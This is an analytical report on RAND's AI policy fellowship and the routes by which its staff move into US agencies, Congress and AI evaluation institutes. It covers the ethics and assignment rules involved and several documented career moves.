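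According to RAND's *James Gimbi*, Gimbi led teams that helped victims of cyberattacks by criminals and foreign states. He also advised the Senate on emerging technology and homeland security through the Congressional Innovation Fellowship, so he had already entered government through a fellowship before he joined RAND. His highest listed degree is a bachelor's in information security. His title at RAND, "visiting technical expert," was also the top grade in one of the 2025 advertisements, with pay from $157,800. RAND was evidently willing to accept years of practical work in place of a doctorate.

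Several of RAND's leaders in this field had also come from government, including Matheny, Alstott, Matan Chorev and Steph Guerra. Alstott joined RAND in 2022, the same year as Matheny, according to VentureBeat's account of the Politico story. By April 2025 he was also running a technology forecasting program at the National Science Foundation, according to SCAI.

RAND has long brought in people from government through other programs. RAND's *Site Map* lists fellowships for Air Force officers and for the Department of Homeland Security alongside the one at CAST. The AI fellowship was new in that it also took people who had never worked for the government and gave them some of the same colleagues.

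Many of the fellows who can be identified were near the start of their careers. Ashley Lin became a fellow before receiving her bachelor's degree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Ashley Lin* shows that she had already done research at CSET and at US Southern Command, the military headquarters for most of Latin America. Marianne Lu was a fellow with a degree from Stanford, according to Lawfare's *Marianne Lu*. Gaurav Sett had two computer science degrees from Georgia Tech and had interned at the Federal Reserve Board and the Washington Post.

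Sett stayed at RAND, and his profile there, *Gaurav Sett*, now lists him as a doctoral student at RAND's graduate school and an assistant policy researcher. The fellowship could therefore lead to a longer career at RAND as well as to a government job.

These nine hires do not show what share of RAND's recruits came from each background, because all nine have public biographies, and people who go on to prominent jobs are more likely to have one. Acharya and Friedman had worked for AI safety organizations, Chessen and Gimbi had held policy posts in government, and the other five came mostly from universities. Some fit more than one description. Lin had worked for a military command, and Huang, though not necessarily an effective altruist, discussed the danger of a reckless AI race on a podcast popular with effective altruists.

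### How many fellows there were

RAND does not appear to have published how many fellows it takes each year. The CAST staff page names seven leaders and no fellows. By contrast, RAND (2026) named all 14 participants in its summer program for graduate students and described their projects.

The size of the staff is better documented. In late 2023 Nevo told VentureBeat that the Meselson Center had only a handful of researchers, though it had money to grow. A 2026 job advertisement, *Associate Director of Operations, CAST*, lists about 75 full-time staff at the combined center, including ten in operations and administration, less than three years after its two predecessors started. The figure probably leaves out fellows, who receive stipends and often work part-time. CAST was hiring enough people by then that the duties in another RAND job advertisement, *AI / Bio Research Project Manager for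 CAST (Term)*, included running "high-velocity hiring processes" and renewing contracts.

The gifts do not show how many fellows there were either. If the stipends are annual, $1 million would pay for five fellows at the top of the range or 25 at the bottom, before insurance and other costs. Renewals also complicate the count, because one person could hold six fellowships in a row over three years. Without a full list of fellows, it is possible to name some who later worked in government but not to calculate how often a fellowship led there.

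## By what routes can think-tank staff work in government?

A RAND fellow who wants to work in government has to find a separate post there. Taking an ordinary government job or a political appointment normally means leaving RAND. People can keep an outside employer while working for the government if they have a part-time expert post, an assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) or a congressional fellowship.

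| Route | Who pays | Who supervises | How long | Ethics rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federal job | Agency | Agency manager | Permanent or fixed term | Full federal rules |
| Political appointment | Agency | Senior officials | Usually no longer than the administration | Full federal rules, often plus a presidential ethics pledge |
| Expert or consultant | Agency, unless unpaid | Agency | Up to a year at a time, or occasional days | Federal rules, lighter for people who work 130 days a year or fewer |
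| IPA assignment | Outside employer, agency or both | Usually the agency, under a written agreement | Two years, plus up to two more | Most federal conflict-of-interest laws |
| Congressional fellowship | Outside sponsor | Congressional office | Temporary, one or two years for Horizon fellows | House or Senate rules |

### Leaving RAND for a federal job

Agencies usually advertise a job, rank the applicants and give some preference to veterans, which can take months. For some technical jobs, they can use "direct-hire authority" to skip the ranking. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, noted in *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) that agencies routinely hired scientists and engineers this way. This authority might help a computer scientist from CAST but not a policy analyst with a degree in security studies.

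An official who joins from RAND can't take an outside salary for government work. For a year, they should normally stay out of any contract or similar matter in which RAND is a party, unless the agency approves. They can usually still work on a general AI policy that RAND has written about.

Political appointees don't go through the same competition. The president or an agency head picks them to carry out the administration's program, and most leave by the time that administration ends. The same conflict-of-interest laws apply to them, and presidents often add their own conditions. The Center for Presidential Transition's *Ready to Serve* advises applicants to review the incoming administration's ethics policies. A researcher can go straight into a senior job by appointment, but their chances depend heavily on who is president.

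### Part-time experts and Alstott's two jobs

An agency can appoint an expert or consultant for up to a year at a time, or for occasional days, without the usual competitive hiring process. If the agency expects the person to work no more than 130 days in a year, they usually count as a "special government employee." Special government employees often have another job, and several conflict-of-interest rules are looser for them. They still need a waiver to work on a government matter that would directly affect their outside employer's finances.

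Jeff Alstott's forecasting job at the National Science Foundation (NSF) may have been of this kind. SCAI gave his title there as "expert" and listed him as a senior researcher and professor at RAND at the same time.

Neither RAND nor NSF appears to have published the legal basis for this arrangement. Alstott's title suggests an expert appointment, since "expert" is the term in the law on temporary appointments. But NSF also brings in many outside scientists on IPA assignments, which can be part-time, so RAND could have lent him to NSF. Any pay for the NSF work would have come from NSF if he was an appointed expert, but could have come from RAND if he was on an IPA assignment. Under either arrangement, conflict-of-interest laws would have barred him from taking part in a decision on a grant to RAND.

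### Who can use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

Congress passed the Intergovernmental Personnel Act in 1970 so that federal agencies could exchange staff with state and local governments and universities. It now also covers some nonprofits. Under Title 5 of the U.S. Code, a nonprofit qualifies if one of its principal functions is to provide research, advice or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. Federally funded research and development centers also qualify.

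RAND very likely meets both tests. It runs several such centers, including the National Defense Research Institute. CAST is not part of any of them, so its staff would probably rely on RAND's status as a nonprofit that does research for governments. The agency that wants to borrow someone certifies the nonprofit after checking its founding documents, bylaws and tax status, and other agencies can accept that certification.

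The rules are harder for RAND's temporary staff to meet. eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) requires at least 90 days in a "career position" with the outside employer, but doesn't define the term. A permanent RAND researcher would qualify after three months. A fellow on a six-month stipend probably would not, and may not even count as a RAND employee. It is unclear whether fixed-term staff qualify, though the three-year renewable posts that RAND advertised in 2026 look more like career positions than the earlier one-year posts did. The IPA is therefore least useful to the newcomers for whom RAND designed its fellowship.

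An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more. After four continuous years, the person must return to the outside employer for at least 12 months before taking another assignment. Assignments separated by 60 days or less count as continuous. Either organization can end an assignment early. It ends automatically if the person leaves the outside employer, so someone who resigned from RAND partway through would need a different appointment to stay in government.

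The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, tells agencies in its *Intergovernment Personnel Act* not to offer permanent jobs to people on assignment or use the program "to facilitate career changes." It also says that managers should start the process, and that they should do so to benefit both organizations, not to suit an individual employee.

### Who pays for an assignment, and who is in charge

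Most people on assignment stay on their outside employer's payroll, an arrangement known as a detail. The agency and the employer negotiate whether the agency reimburses all, some or none of the cost. OPM advises that the organization that benefits more should pay more. If the outside salary is below the federal rate for the position, the agency makes up the difference. People can instead receive a temporary federal appointment with a federal salary, but the four agencies that GAO studied used only details.

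Two people with the same government job title could have different funders. If RAND lent a researcher to an agency without reimbursement, RAND would be paying for government work, possibly with donors' money. If the agency reimbursed RAND in full, taxpayers would pay. A biography that lists only the government title will not show which arrangement applied.

Each assignment needs a written agreement covering the person's duties, pay and supervision. The agency normally directs the daily work. People on assignment can lead projects and give federal employees tasks, but under current OPM guidance they cannot write performance reviews or discipline staff. OPM's guidance was vaguer when GAO did its study, and agencies' practices varied widely. NASA let people on assignment manage their subordinates' performance, while the General Services Administration didn't let them supervise anyone.

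GAO found that agencies mostly arranged assignments through existing relationships with organizations or people, and rarely through formal announcements. That gives an advantage to a think tank whose leaders have recently worked in government. But the program is small. Each of the four agencies took in fewer than 100 people a year between fiscal years 2016 and 2020, less than 1 percent of its civilian workforce.

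OPM lacks complete data on these assignments, so it can't reliably count how many RAND staff have had one. Agencies keep their own copies of the agreements, and Senator Cruz requested the Commerce Department's copies in a July 2024 letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

### Which conflict laws apply

The act was written mainly for state and local employees, but the U.S. Code's *Assignments to and from States* also covers people from nonprofits and universities. Under the same provisions, someone on a detail counts as a federal employee for the purposes of many ethics laws.

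The most important conflict-of-interest law is section 208 of the federal criminal code, which bars people working in government from taking a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or their outside employer's. Sections 203 and 205 restrict representing outsiders in dealings with the government. Section 207 limits what people can do after they leave government, including lobbying officials on a specific contract or case they handled while there. Energy Department officials told GAO that such limits had led some candidates to turn down assignments.

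Section 209, which bars outside pay for government work, also applies, but the act expressly allows the outside employer to keep paying staff on detail. In practice, section 209 should mainly prevent extra payments, such as a bonus from a donor for taking the government post.

A RAND researcher on assignment could not help decide whether RAND won a contract. But section 208 covers the employer's finances, not those of the employer's donors, and a general AI policy would rarely affect RAND's income directly. The researcher could therefore usually work on a policy that one of RAND's donors strongly favored.

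Under the Office of Government Ethics guidance *Application of the Financial Disclosure Requirements to Detailees* (2002), people on detail must file public financial reports if their positions fall into certain categories, generally senior ones. Those doing ad hoc work outside an established position generally don't have to, though the agency may require a confidential report.

### Ben Buchanan's assignment to the White House

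Before he joined RAND, Matheny used the act to bring Ben Buchanan into the White House from Georgetown University, where Buchanan directed the CyberAI project at CSET. The move is an unusually well-documented example of how an assignment works.

The Washington Examiner obtained the documents through a freedom of information request. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. Buchanan helped develop the administration's AI policies and its restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China.

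Although CSET depended on Open Philanthropy, the reimbursement meant taxpayers paid for Buchanan's work at the White House. The assignment fits the pattern GAO found, since Matheny recruited someone from an organization he had run. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." He added that President Trump had also used the act to hire AI experts.

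### Who may pay a congressional fellow

The same act lets nonprofits like Horizon pay fellows in federal agencies, but almost certainly not in congressional offices. Bordelon (2023), in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, wrote that it lets them pay fellows "working on Capitol Hill or in the federal government."

The act allows assignments to a "federal agency," defined to cover executive agencies, the courts and several legislative bodies, including the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden. The definition leaves out the House, the Senate, their committees and members' offices. OPM may add "similar agencies" in the legislative branch, but its regulation only repeats the statute's list, and a senator's office has little in common with the legislative bodies on it.

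Outside groups can pay congressional fellows because the House and Senate both exempt programs that mainly educate the participant from their bans on private subsidies for official work. The practice is much older than the interest in AI. The American Political Science Association's program, described in APSA's *Fellowship FAQs*, recently included health professionals sponsored by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation.

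The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) defines a fellow as someone in an established mid-career program who is still paid by a sponsoring employer. A recent graduate might count as an intern, but an outside sponsor can pay interns too. House members may choose their own fellows, but they may not raise money for the program that provides them.

House offices may not give fellows duties that benefit the sponsor, other than by adding to the fellow's knowledge. In an example from the House ethics manual, a drug company pays a scientist to spend a year with the Science Committee. The committee may accept her as long as she doesn't work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. The House technically can't enforce its rules against fellows it doesn't employ, so the House Ethics Committee recommends that offices require them to comply.

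The Senate requires more disclosure. Under the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, anyone who works full-time in the Senate for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow its code of conduct. If an outside group pays someone for more than four weeks' work, the supervisor must report who is paying and how much. These reports are public, so Senate fellowships should leave the kind of record that is missing for IPA assignments. Fellows who stay more than 60 days and earn above a threshold ($150,160 in 2025) must also disclose their own finances.

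According to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, a fellow whose money comes mainly from one company, individual or industry may not work on issues related to that funder's interests. The committee doesn't say whether "interests" includes policy goals as well as financial ones. If it does, a fellow paid mainly by one donor who wants AI regulation could be barred from working on AI policy. If it covers only financial interests, as the House's drug company example might suggest, the same fellow could probably do that work.

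### How Horizon places its fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service funds its fellows for one to two years in full-time policy jobs in Washington, with salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000. Fellows also get ten weeks of part-time remote training and help finding a host. Horizon has placed fellows in parts of government including the White House and the Departments of War and Commerce. It also recruits people early in their careers. In *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), Binghamton University encouraged current students and recent graduates to apply for the 2027 group.

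In October 2023, Bordelon counted more than a dozen Horizon AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. In 2022, Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows. Horizon's cofounder Remco Zwetsloot said Horizon does not direct fellows to particular congressional offices and the program does not exist to pursue particular policies. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides.

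The rules that apply to a Horizon fellow depend on the host. A fellow in the Senate follows Senate rules, while one at RAND is not in government. For a fellow in an agency, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act is one possible legal basis for the placement. If agencies have accepted Horizon fellows under the act, they may be interpreting "career position" loosely, and some of RAND's fixed-term staff could qualify too.

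A placement can also lead to a permanent job. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon AI fellow as a full-time employee on a Senate salary.

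## Who moved from RAND into federal agencies and Congress?

In spring 2025, RAND told job applicants that TASP's alumni had "gone on to important roles" at the National Security Council, the Commerce Department, the Defense Department and Congress, among other places. It gave no names, numbers or dates. Leaving aside the offices that test AI models, public biographies confirm one move from the fellowship into the White House or a federal agency, that of Ashley Lin, who went to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. None yet confirms a move to Congress. Other fellows almost certainly made such moves, since RAND had little to gain from inventing a claim that applicants could ask about in an interview.

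### RAND's list of destinations

Within a few months, RAND had replaced the Commerce Department on its list with two of the department's parts, the US AI Safety Institute and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of advanced chips. The change appeared in an advertisement with a July deadline. RAND may have been describing the same people more precisely, so the new names don't necessarily reflect new moves.

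RAND didn't say whom it counts as alumni. They could include fellows on a stipend, salaried researchers, part-time staff and even Horizon fellows who spent a year at RAND with outside funding. One person who worked at Commerce and then at the National Security Council could account for two of the employers listed. So the list is decent evidence that at least one person from TASP went to each employer, but the total could be a handful of people or several dozen.

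Some other fellowships publish far more about their fellows. Open Philanthropy named all 15 people in the first class of its own Technology Policy Fellowship and described their placements. The nonprofit TechCongress does the same for its Congressional Innovation Fellowship, which James Gimbi held before he joined RAND. Its *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists Alexander Koch, an engineer, with the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and Daniel Reichert, a cryptography specialist, with Senator Ron Wyden.

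The comparison is a little unfair to RAND because those programs place people in policy jobs, so they know from the first day where each fellow works. RAND's fellows find their next jobs themselves, and RAND would have to track them after they leave. Some may also work in intelligence or defense and prefer not to appear on a public list. But RAND knew enough about its alumni to advertise where they worked.

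### What counts as a documented move

A person reasonably counts as having moved from RAND into government if a public professional biography or an employer's page shows a post at RAND followed by one in government. This test excludes rumors and automatically compiled web profiles, which can confuse two people with the same name or present an old job as current.

A page from CSET, Jason Matheny's former center, shows how easy the test can be to meet. The page, *Emily Weinstein*, describes Weinstein's research on China's technology, then lists a current post, held on an IPA assignment, as senior adviser in the Commerce Department office that oversees export controls. A reader can see both employers, their order and the legal route in a few lines. Weinstein moved from CSET, so the move doesn't count toward RAND's total.

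Official staff lists are less useful. OSTP (2023), the White House science office, published the names and titles of more than 130 people who worked there on October 2, 2023, four weeks before President Biden signed his order on AI. The list includes Steph Guerra, now director of CAST, as assistant director for health security and biodefense. But it doesn't give anyone's previous employer, so it can't be used on its own to identify former RAND fellows.

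The list labels some people by the program that sent them, including two Air Force fellows and two from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, but it labels nobody as a RAND or Horizon fellow. Lin, Jeff Alstott, Sella Nevo and Sihao Huang are missing from it, which is weak evidence about the fellowship as a whole. Open Philanthropy had made its first gift for the program only six months earlier, so few fellows could have finished a term. The list also leaves out the National Security Council, the first place RAND named.

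Congress publishes its employees' names, titles and pay, but these records have the same drawback. The Senate's public reports on outside funding would cover a fellow whom RAND was still paying, but not one who had left RAND and was on an ordinary Senate salary.

### Ashley Lin's move to the White House

Two biographies together show that Lin moved from a RAND fellowship to the White House science office. The earlier one, from the Foundation for American Innovation, lists her as a Technology and Security Policy Fellow at RAND who was about to receive her bachelor's degree from Georgetown. The later one, from Georgetown University, lists her as strategic coordinator at the White House science office and "previously" at RAND. By then she had her bachelor's degree and was studying for a master's in security studies.

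Georgetown's undated biography of Lin refers to the Department of War, a name the Trump administration brought back for the Defense Department in September 2025, so she held the White House post under President Trump. Neither biography gives the month she left RAND, so she may have spent six months at RAND or much longer.

At RAND, Lin studied AI, semiconductors and competition between the United States and China. According to her contributor biography at The Wire China, a news magazine, she also studied how well US export controls were working and how a conflict over Taiwan would affect the supply of computing power. A White House science office needs advice on these subjects, but Georgetown doesn't describe her duties at the White House, and "strategic coordinator" could mean anything from arranging meetings to drafting policy.

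RAND deserves only part of the credit for Lin's move. Besides her research at CSET and for the military, she had worked at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on technology competition with China, and was studying in a Washington program that prepares people for security careers. An employer who had never heard of TASP might have hired her on that record. The fellowship added a recent job in the right field and a well-known name to her résumé, which may have made a difference.

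Her link to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, may also have helped, since a Republican White House might have valued it more than a link to RAND. The biographies don't cover how she got the job.

### Other RAND alumni in government

RAND has sent people into government for decades, so a former RAND employee in a federal AI job did not necessarily come through the fellowship. Three other people made moves that pass the test for RAND as a whole, but none appears to have been a TASP fellow.

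Andrew Lohn led research at RAND, mainly on cybersecurity and AI, before moving to CSET. According to CSET's *Andrew Lohn*, he later served as director for emerging technology on the National Security Council staff while on assignment from CSET.

Radha Plumb became the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer in April 2024. GovCIO Media's *The CAIOs Leading Responsible AI Development Across Government* lists RAND among Plumb's earlier employers, along with Facebook, Google, the White House and the Energy Department. Plumb joined the Defense Department in 2021, two years before RAND received its first gift for the fellowship. With so many other employers, there is little reason to think working at RAND in particular led to the 2024 appointment.

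Sean Duggan followed a more traditional path. He was an analyst in RAND's National Security Research Division before working on Capitol Hill, according to the Wilson Center's *Sean Duggan*. He handled military legislation for Representative Niki Tsongas, worked as a congressional liaison for a Navy submarine program, and then joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office. Heinrich's office later drew attention for hosting a Horizon AI fellow, but Duggan worked on military policy there.

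| Person | Post at RAND | Later government post | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley Lin | TASP fellow | Strategic coordinator, White House science office | In post after September 2025; start not given | Georgetown University, Foundation for American Innovation |
| Andrew Lohn | Information scientist | Director for emerging technology, National Security Council | Not given | CSET |
| Radha Plumb | Not given | Chief digital and AI officer, Defense Department | Joined department in 2021; AI post from April 2024 | GovCIO Media |
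| Sean Duggan | Analyst | Military legislative assistant, House and Senate | Not given | Wilson Center |

Of the four, only Lin clearly started a career in the field with the help of RAND's AI program. Lohn stayed at RAND long enough to lead research there, so RAND probably trained him too, though not through the fellowship. Plumb's and Duggan's biographies don't give enough detail to show whether their time at RAND was formative or brief. Few biographies say how long someone held each post, and people can list a summer at RAND as prominently as five years there.

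### Three leads that don't pass

Sihao Huang studied semiconductor policy as a RAND fellow, an obvious background for a government job, but neither of two sources confirms that Huang took one. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Huang talked of working "in US policy," which could refer to the fellowship itself. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Sihao Huang* lists research in Beijing, an aerospace start-up and a physics and engineering degree from MIT, but no government post. The page omits the RAND fellowship, so it may also omit a government job. Without a better source, Huang does not belong in the table.

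Alstott held his White House jobs before he joined RAND, and he worked for the National Science Foundation without leaving RAND. SCAI doesn't give a starting date for the foundation job. Even if it began after he joined RAND, counting it with Lin's would be misleading, because Alstott ran the center and didn't need a fellowship to introduce him to federal agencies.

Nevo's published biographies list Google and RAND but no government employer. His replacement as director of CAST doesn't by itself show that he moved into government, though it would have been a natural time to do so.

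### Fellows from Horizon

Horizon's placements are the easiest to mistake for RAND's. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, most of Horizon's early fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, TASP's main subjects. Matheny also once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

Horizon's presence in Congress is much better documented. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and names the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, as a host. Binghamton University lists placements at the State Department, the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

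Most of these fellows did not need to go through RAND. One worked at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another at BIS, and both received offers to stay in government after the fellowship. The BIS fellow had researched export controls and the combined risks of AI and biology, which could easily have been a TASP project, so someone who knew only the fellow's subject and employer might well guess that RAND had sent them.

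A Horizon fellow who spent a year at RAND and then joined an agency would be harder to classify, because Horizon would have selected, trained and paid the fellow, while RAND would have provided the colleagues and the research. Both organizations could fairly call this person an alumnus, so a careful count would list such people separately. No public biography of a Horizon fellow has yet confirmed such a move.

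### More people are known to have moved to RAND

Far more people are known to have moved from government to RAND's AI work than in the other direction. Matheny, Alstott, Guerra, Matan Chorev, Matt Chessen and Gimbi had all worked in the executive branch or the Senate before joining RAND.

Emma Borden and Christian Chung bring the number to at least eight. Borden spent 2021 to 2025 in the Defense Department's policy office, where her posts included principal director for Russia, Ukraine and Eurasia. *Emma Borden*, a biography from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists her as associate director of RAND's center on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence. Chung worked in the intelligence agencies for more than a decade before starting a doctorate at Princeton. According to CNAS's *Christian Chung*, he was a fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and then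 at TASP, while also serving as an intelligence officer in the Navy Reserve.

Much of the difference between eight arrivals and one departure probably comes from how organizations publish biographies. RAND and conference organizers publish biographies of people who currently work at RAND, which list their earlier jobs. Once a fellow leaves, RAND has little reason to update the page. The new employer may not publish anything about a junior official, and many officials in security jobs keep a low profile. Lin's move might have gone unnoticed if she had not also been a student with a biography on a university website.

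The people who came to TASP from government still matter for understanding the fellowship, because a young researcher could ask a former diplomat how the State Department makes decisions, or a former Pentagon official who to call about a job. Chung and Chessen were fellows themselves, on the same kind of stipend as the young researchers. For them, the fellowship was a way to leave government work, at least for a time.

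### The Biden and Trump administrations

The only confirmed move from the fellowship came under Trump, but most of the moves RAND advertised probably happened under Biden. RAND didn't give dates, so this is an inference from the timing. The fellowship began in 2023, which left well over a year for fellows to join the Biden administration. Trump had been in office for only a few months when RAND published its first list in spring 2025, so anyone on it who had joined an agency under him must have done so quickly, during a change of administration.

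After Biden left office, most of his administration's top AI officials went to universities and think tanks, while some joined AI companies, according to the technology publication Pirate Wires. It reviewed what 35 former Biden AI policy staff and 10 people from a Defense Department office were doing. Borden's move from the Pentagon to RAND fits this pattern. When a party loses the White House, think tanks with closer ties to that party gain experienced people, some of whom may return to government if it wins again.

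RAND staff could still move into government after January 2025. Lin joined the Trump White House with a background in chips and competition with China, subjects that interest both parties. Horizon's placements also support this, since more of its congressional fellows worked for Republicans than for Democrats. A researcher who knows how export controls work can be useful to either party, whatever its members think of AI safety or effective altruism.

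But the two administrations may have wanted different people. Fellows who had written mainly about AI catastrophe might have found more openings under Biden, and those who had written mainly about China more under Trump. One confirmed move is far too few to test this.

### What the missing total hides

Without the total number of fellows, any estimate of how often the fellowship led to government jobs could be far off. If 50 people had finished fellowships and only Lin had joined an agency, the rate would be 2 percent. If nine others had also joined without leaving a public trace, it would be 20 percent. Both figures fit the public record. With 200 former fellows, the same ten moves would be 5 percent, which would look quite ordinary for a policy program.

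It is also impossible to compare groups of fellows to see which kinds of recruits took federal jobs. Lin's background doesn't fit neatly into one group, and a single case can't show whether people from the AI safety community were more likely than their colleagues to enter government, or whether RAND sent more people there as its funding grew.

Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (October 2026) shows how to count careers properly, though it studies a different group. It covers 27 former chief AI officers, the officials responsible for overseeing AI use in federal agencies, and finds that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. Because Brookings started with people who had held the job, it could include those whose next step was unremarkable.

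In *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*, Beaty (2026) follows officials into the AI industry for the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinizes ties between officials and business. A list of people who made a particular move can show that the path is well used, but it can't show what share of officials took it, because it leaves out those who did something else. The table of RAND's alumni has the same weakness and is much shorter.

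Brookings's finding may also apply to some RAND fellows. Lin was already preparing for a security career when she came to RAND, and Chung had spent a decade in one. But chief AI officers are mostly senior people leaving government, while many fellows were students or recent graduates. Six months at RAND could change the career plans of a young computer scientist who had never considered working for an agency, and a study of experienced officials would not detect that effect.

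A similar study of RAND would cover everyone who had held a fellowship or a fixed-term post since 2023, keeping the two groups separate. It would record what each person did before RAND and where they worked a year after leaving. Ideally, it would also follow applicants who narrowly missed a fellowship. If half of the fellows and half of those applicants ended up in government, RAND would have been good at spotting future officials, but the fellowship would have made little difference to their chances of entering government.

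RAND could publish most of this without naming anyone. Even one sentence with the number of people who have completed a fellowship and the number now in federal jobs would be more informative than RAND's list of employers, and it wouldn't expose alumni in sensitive posts.

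## Who moved from RAND into AI evaluation bodies?

Bilva Chandra very probably worked for RAND before joining the US AI Safety Institute, though no public biography lists both jobs. Bill Anderson-Samways worked for RAND and Britain's AI Security Institute at the same time. No public biography yet shows a move from RAND to the European Union's AI Office.

RAND claims more than this but doesn't name anyone. In spring 2025, it told job applicants that TASP alumni had gone to the British institute and the EU AI Office, and it later added the American institute to the list.

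### What the evaluation bodies do

The American and British institutes test advanced AI models to learn what they can do and how dangerous they might be. NIST (2024), the agency that houses the American institute, told Congress that the institute would test models before companies released them, covering areas such as cyberattacks, AI-generated media, and chemical and biological weapons. The institute would also write voluntary guidelines for companies. Britain's AISI also studies criminal misuse and AI systems that act on their own, and develops protections against these risks.

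The EU AI Office has a broader job, which includes both promoting AI development in Europe and applying the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, according to its director, Lucilla Sioli, in CSIS's *Inside Europe's AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli*. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* indicates that the other 100 do different work. A RAND alumnus there might test models, work on research funding, or check whether a company had followed the law.

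Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes knowledge of both AI and security. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, researchers first work out how an attack might happen and which steps most attackers would fail at. They then write tasks that measure how much the model helps with those steps, run the model many times and grade its answers. They also have to draw out the model's best performance, for example by giving it search tools or training it further, because a model that fails when asked a simple question may succeed with that help. They then have to explain the results to officials, who may know little about biology or AI.

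Few people can do all of this well, so the institutes hire people with different backgrounds. AISI has more than 100 technical staff from companies, universities and nonprofit laboratories, and its policy teams include people from the prime minister's office and the security services. A British job advertisement, copied in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, was for someone with broad knowledge of AI research and safety and deep expertise in one area. The job included quick research on questions from policymakers, much like the rapid-response work by RAND's residents.

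Work at an AI evaluation body can appeal to researchers who want to influence policy. In *Reflections on AISI*, a former chief scientist of the British institute wrote that research there "translates unusually directly into policy and action." The writer was trying to attract recruits, so the account is favorable, but the attraction it describes is real. Government testers may already have meetings with the officials whom RAND researchers have to persuade to read their papers.

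Recruits can also come from outside RAND. IFP's *Jason Liang* describes a member of the American institute's technical staff who tests models for national security risks. Liang had not worked at RAND, but had a degree in computer science and mathematics from MIT and experience of AI and policy as a product manager at the AI company Scale AI and a technology fellow in the House of Representatives.

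### RAND's own testing teams

RAND also tests AI models, so some of its staff have done much of the same work as government testers. In 2025 its AI Capability Evaluations team was studying whether AI models and agents could increase biological risks. The team's new research associates would work with biosecurity experts, machine learning engineers and policy researchers to describe possible threats, design and run tests, and explain the results to policymakers.

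RAND required these associates to have a bachelor's degree and know how to program in Python. It preferred people who had used Inspect, testing software the British institute created, so a RAND tester might already know the institute's tools. It also valued experience with government cloud systems. The job paid $47,100 to $156,500, depending on seniority, so it was open to people early in their careers.

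Staff on Canary, the testing project that RAND runs with METR, gain similar experience.

RAND has also studied how well such tests work. A model may answer difficult questions about viruses without being much help to a novice in a laboratory. In a "human uplift study," researchers compare how well people do a task with and without AI, usually assigning them to groups at random. Signature Science (2026), which designs such studies, described a RAND-led review of the field whose researchers interviewed one of the company's specialists. A government tester could use this work to judge whether a high score on a written test is a reason for concern.

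Some fellows also had relevant skills. RAND's *Kevin Wei* lists Wei as a fellow from 2023 to 2025 whose research interests included the science of AI evaluations. Wei had a law degree from Harvard and a master's in computer science. This unusual combination could be useful to an office that both tests models and writes guidelines. Wei later became an adjunct analyst at RAND, so fellows with the right skills for a government testing job did not necessarily take one.

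### Bilva Chandra and the US institute

The evidence that Bilva Chandra moved from RAND to the US AI Safety Institute comes from two pages, neither of which is enough on its own. RAND published Chandra's *Analyzing Harms from AI-Generated Images and Safeguarding Online Authenticity* on March 13, 2024. The paper covers those harms and how US policy could help people tell which images are real. The International Journalism Festival's page *Bilva Chandra* lists her as a former leader of the institute's work on synthetic media (AI-generated images, video and audio), but it doesn't mention RAND or give dates.

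Chandra almost certainly worked on the paper before she joined the institute. The Biden administration announced the institute on November 1, 2023, and it got its first director on February 7, 2024, five weeks before RAND published the paper. If she had worked at the institute first, she would have had to join when it barely had any staff, leave within a few months and then write for RAND. She much more likely left for the institute shortly before or after RAND published the paper.

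Her job at RAND remains unclear. The paper appeared in RAND's Expert Insights series under her name alone, so she was probably on its staff, but neither page gives her title there. She may have been a TASP fellow, a salaried researcher or an outside contributor. Her move from RAND to the institute is therefore probable, but her link to the fellowship is a guess until a biography or RAND staff page confirms her role.

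Her earlier jobs may have mattered more to the institute. She had worked on the safety of the image generator DALL-E at OpenAI and worked against hostile foreign governments at LinkedIn. The RAND paper would have shown that she could also write about the subject for policymakers. She now works at Google DeepMind, which is also on RAND's list of employers.

### The UK institute, the EU office and a move to RAND

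Anderson-Samways's work for RAND and the British institute overlapped, so it doesn't count as a move from one to the other. IAPS's *Bill Anderson-Samways* describes him as a senior researcher at IAPS, the AI policy think tank, who spent most of his time as a contract researcher at RAND. He was also on a part-time secondment to the institute, but the biography doesn't identify the employer that lent him or who paid for his time.

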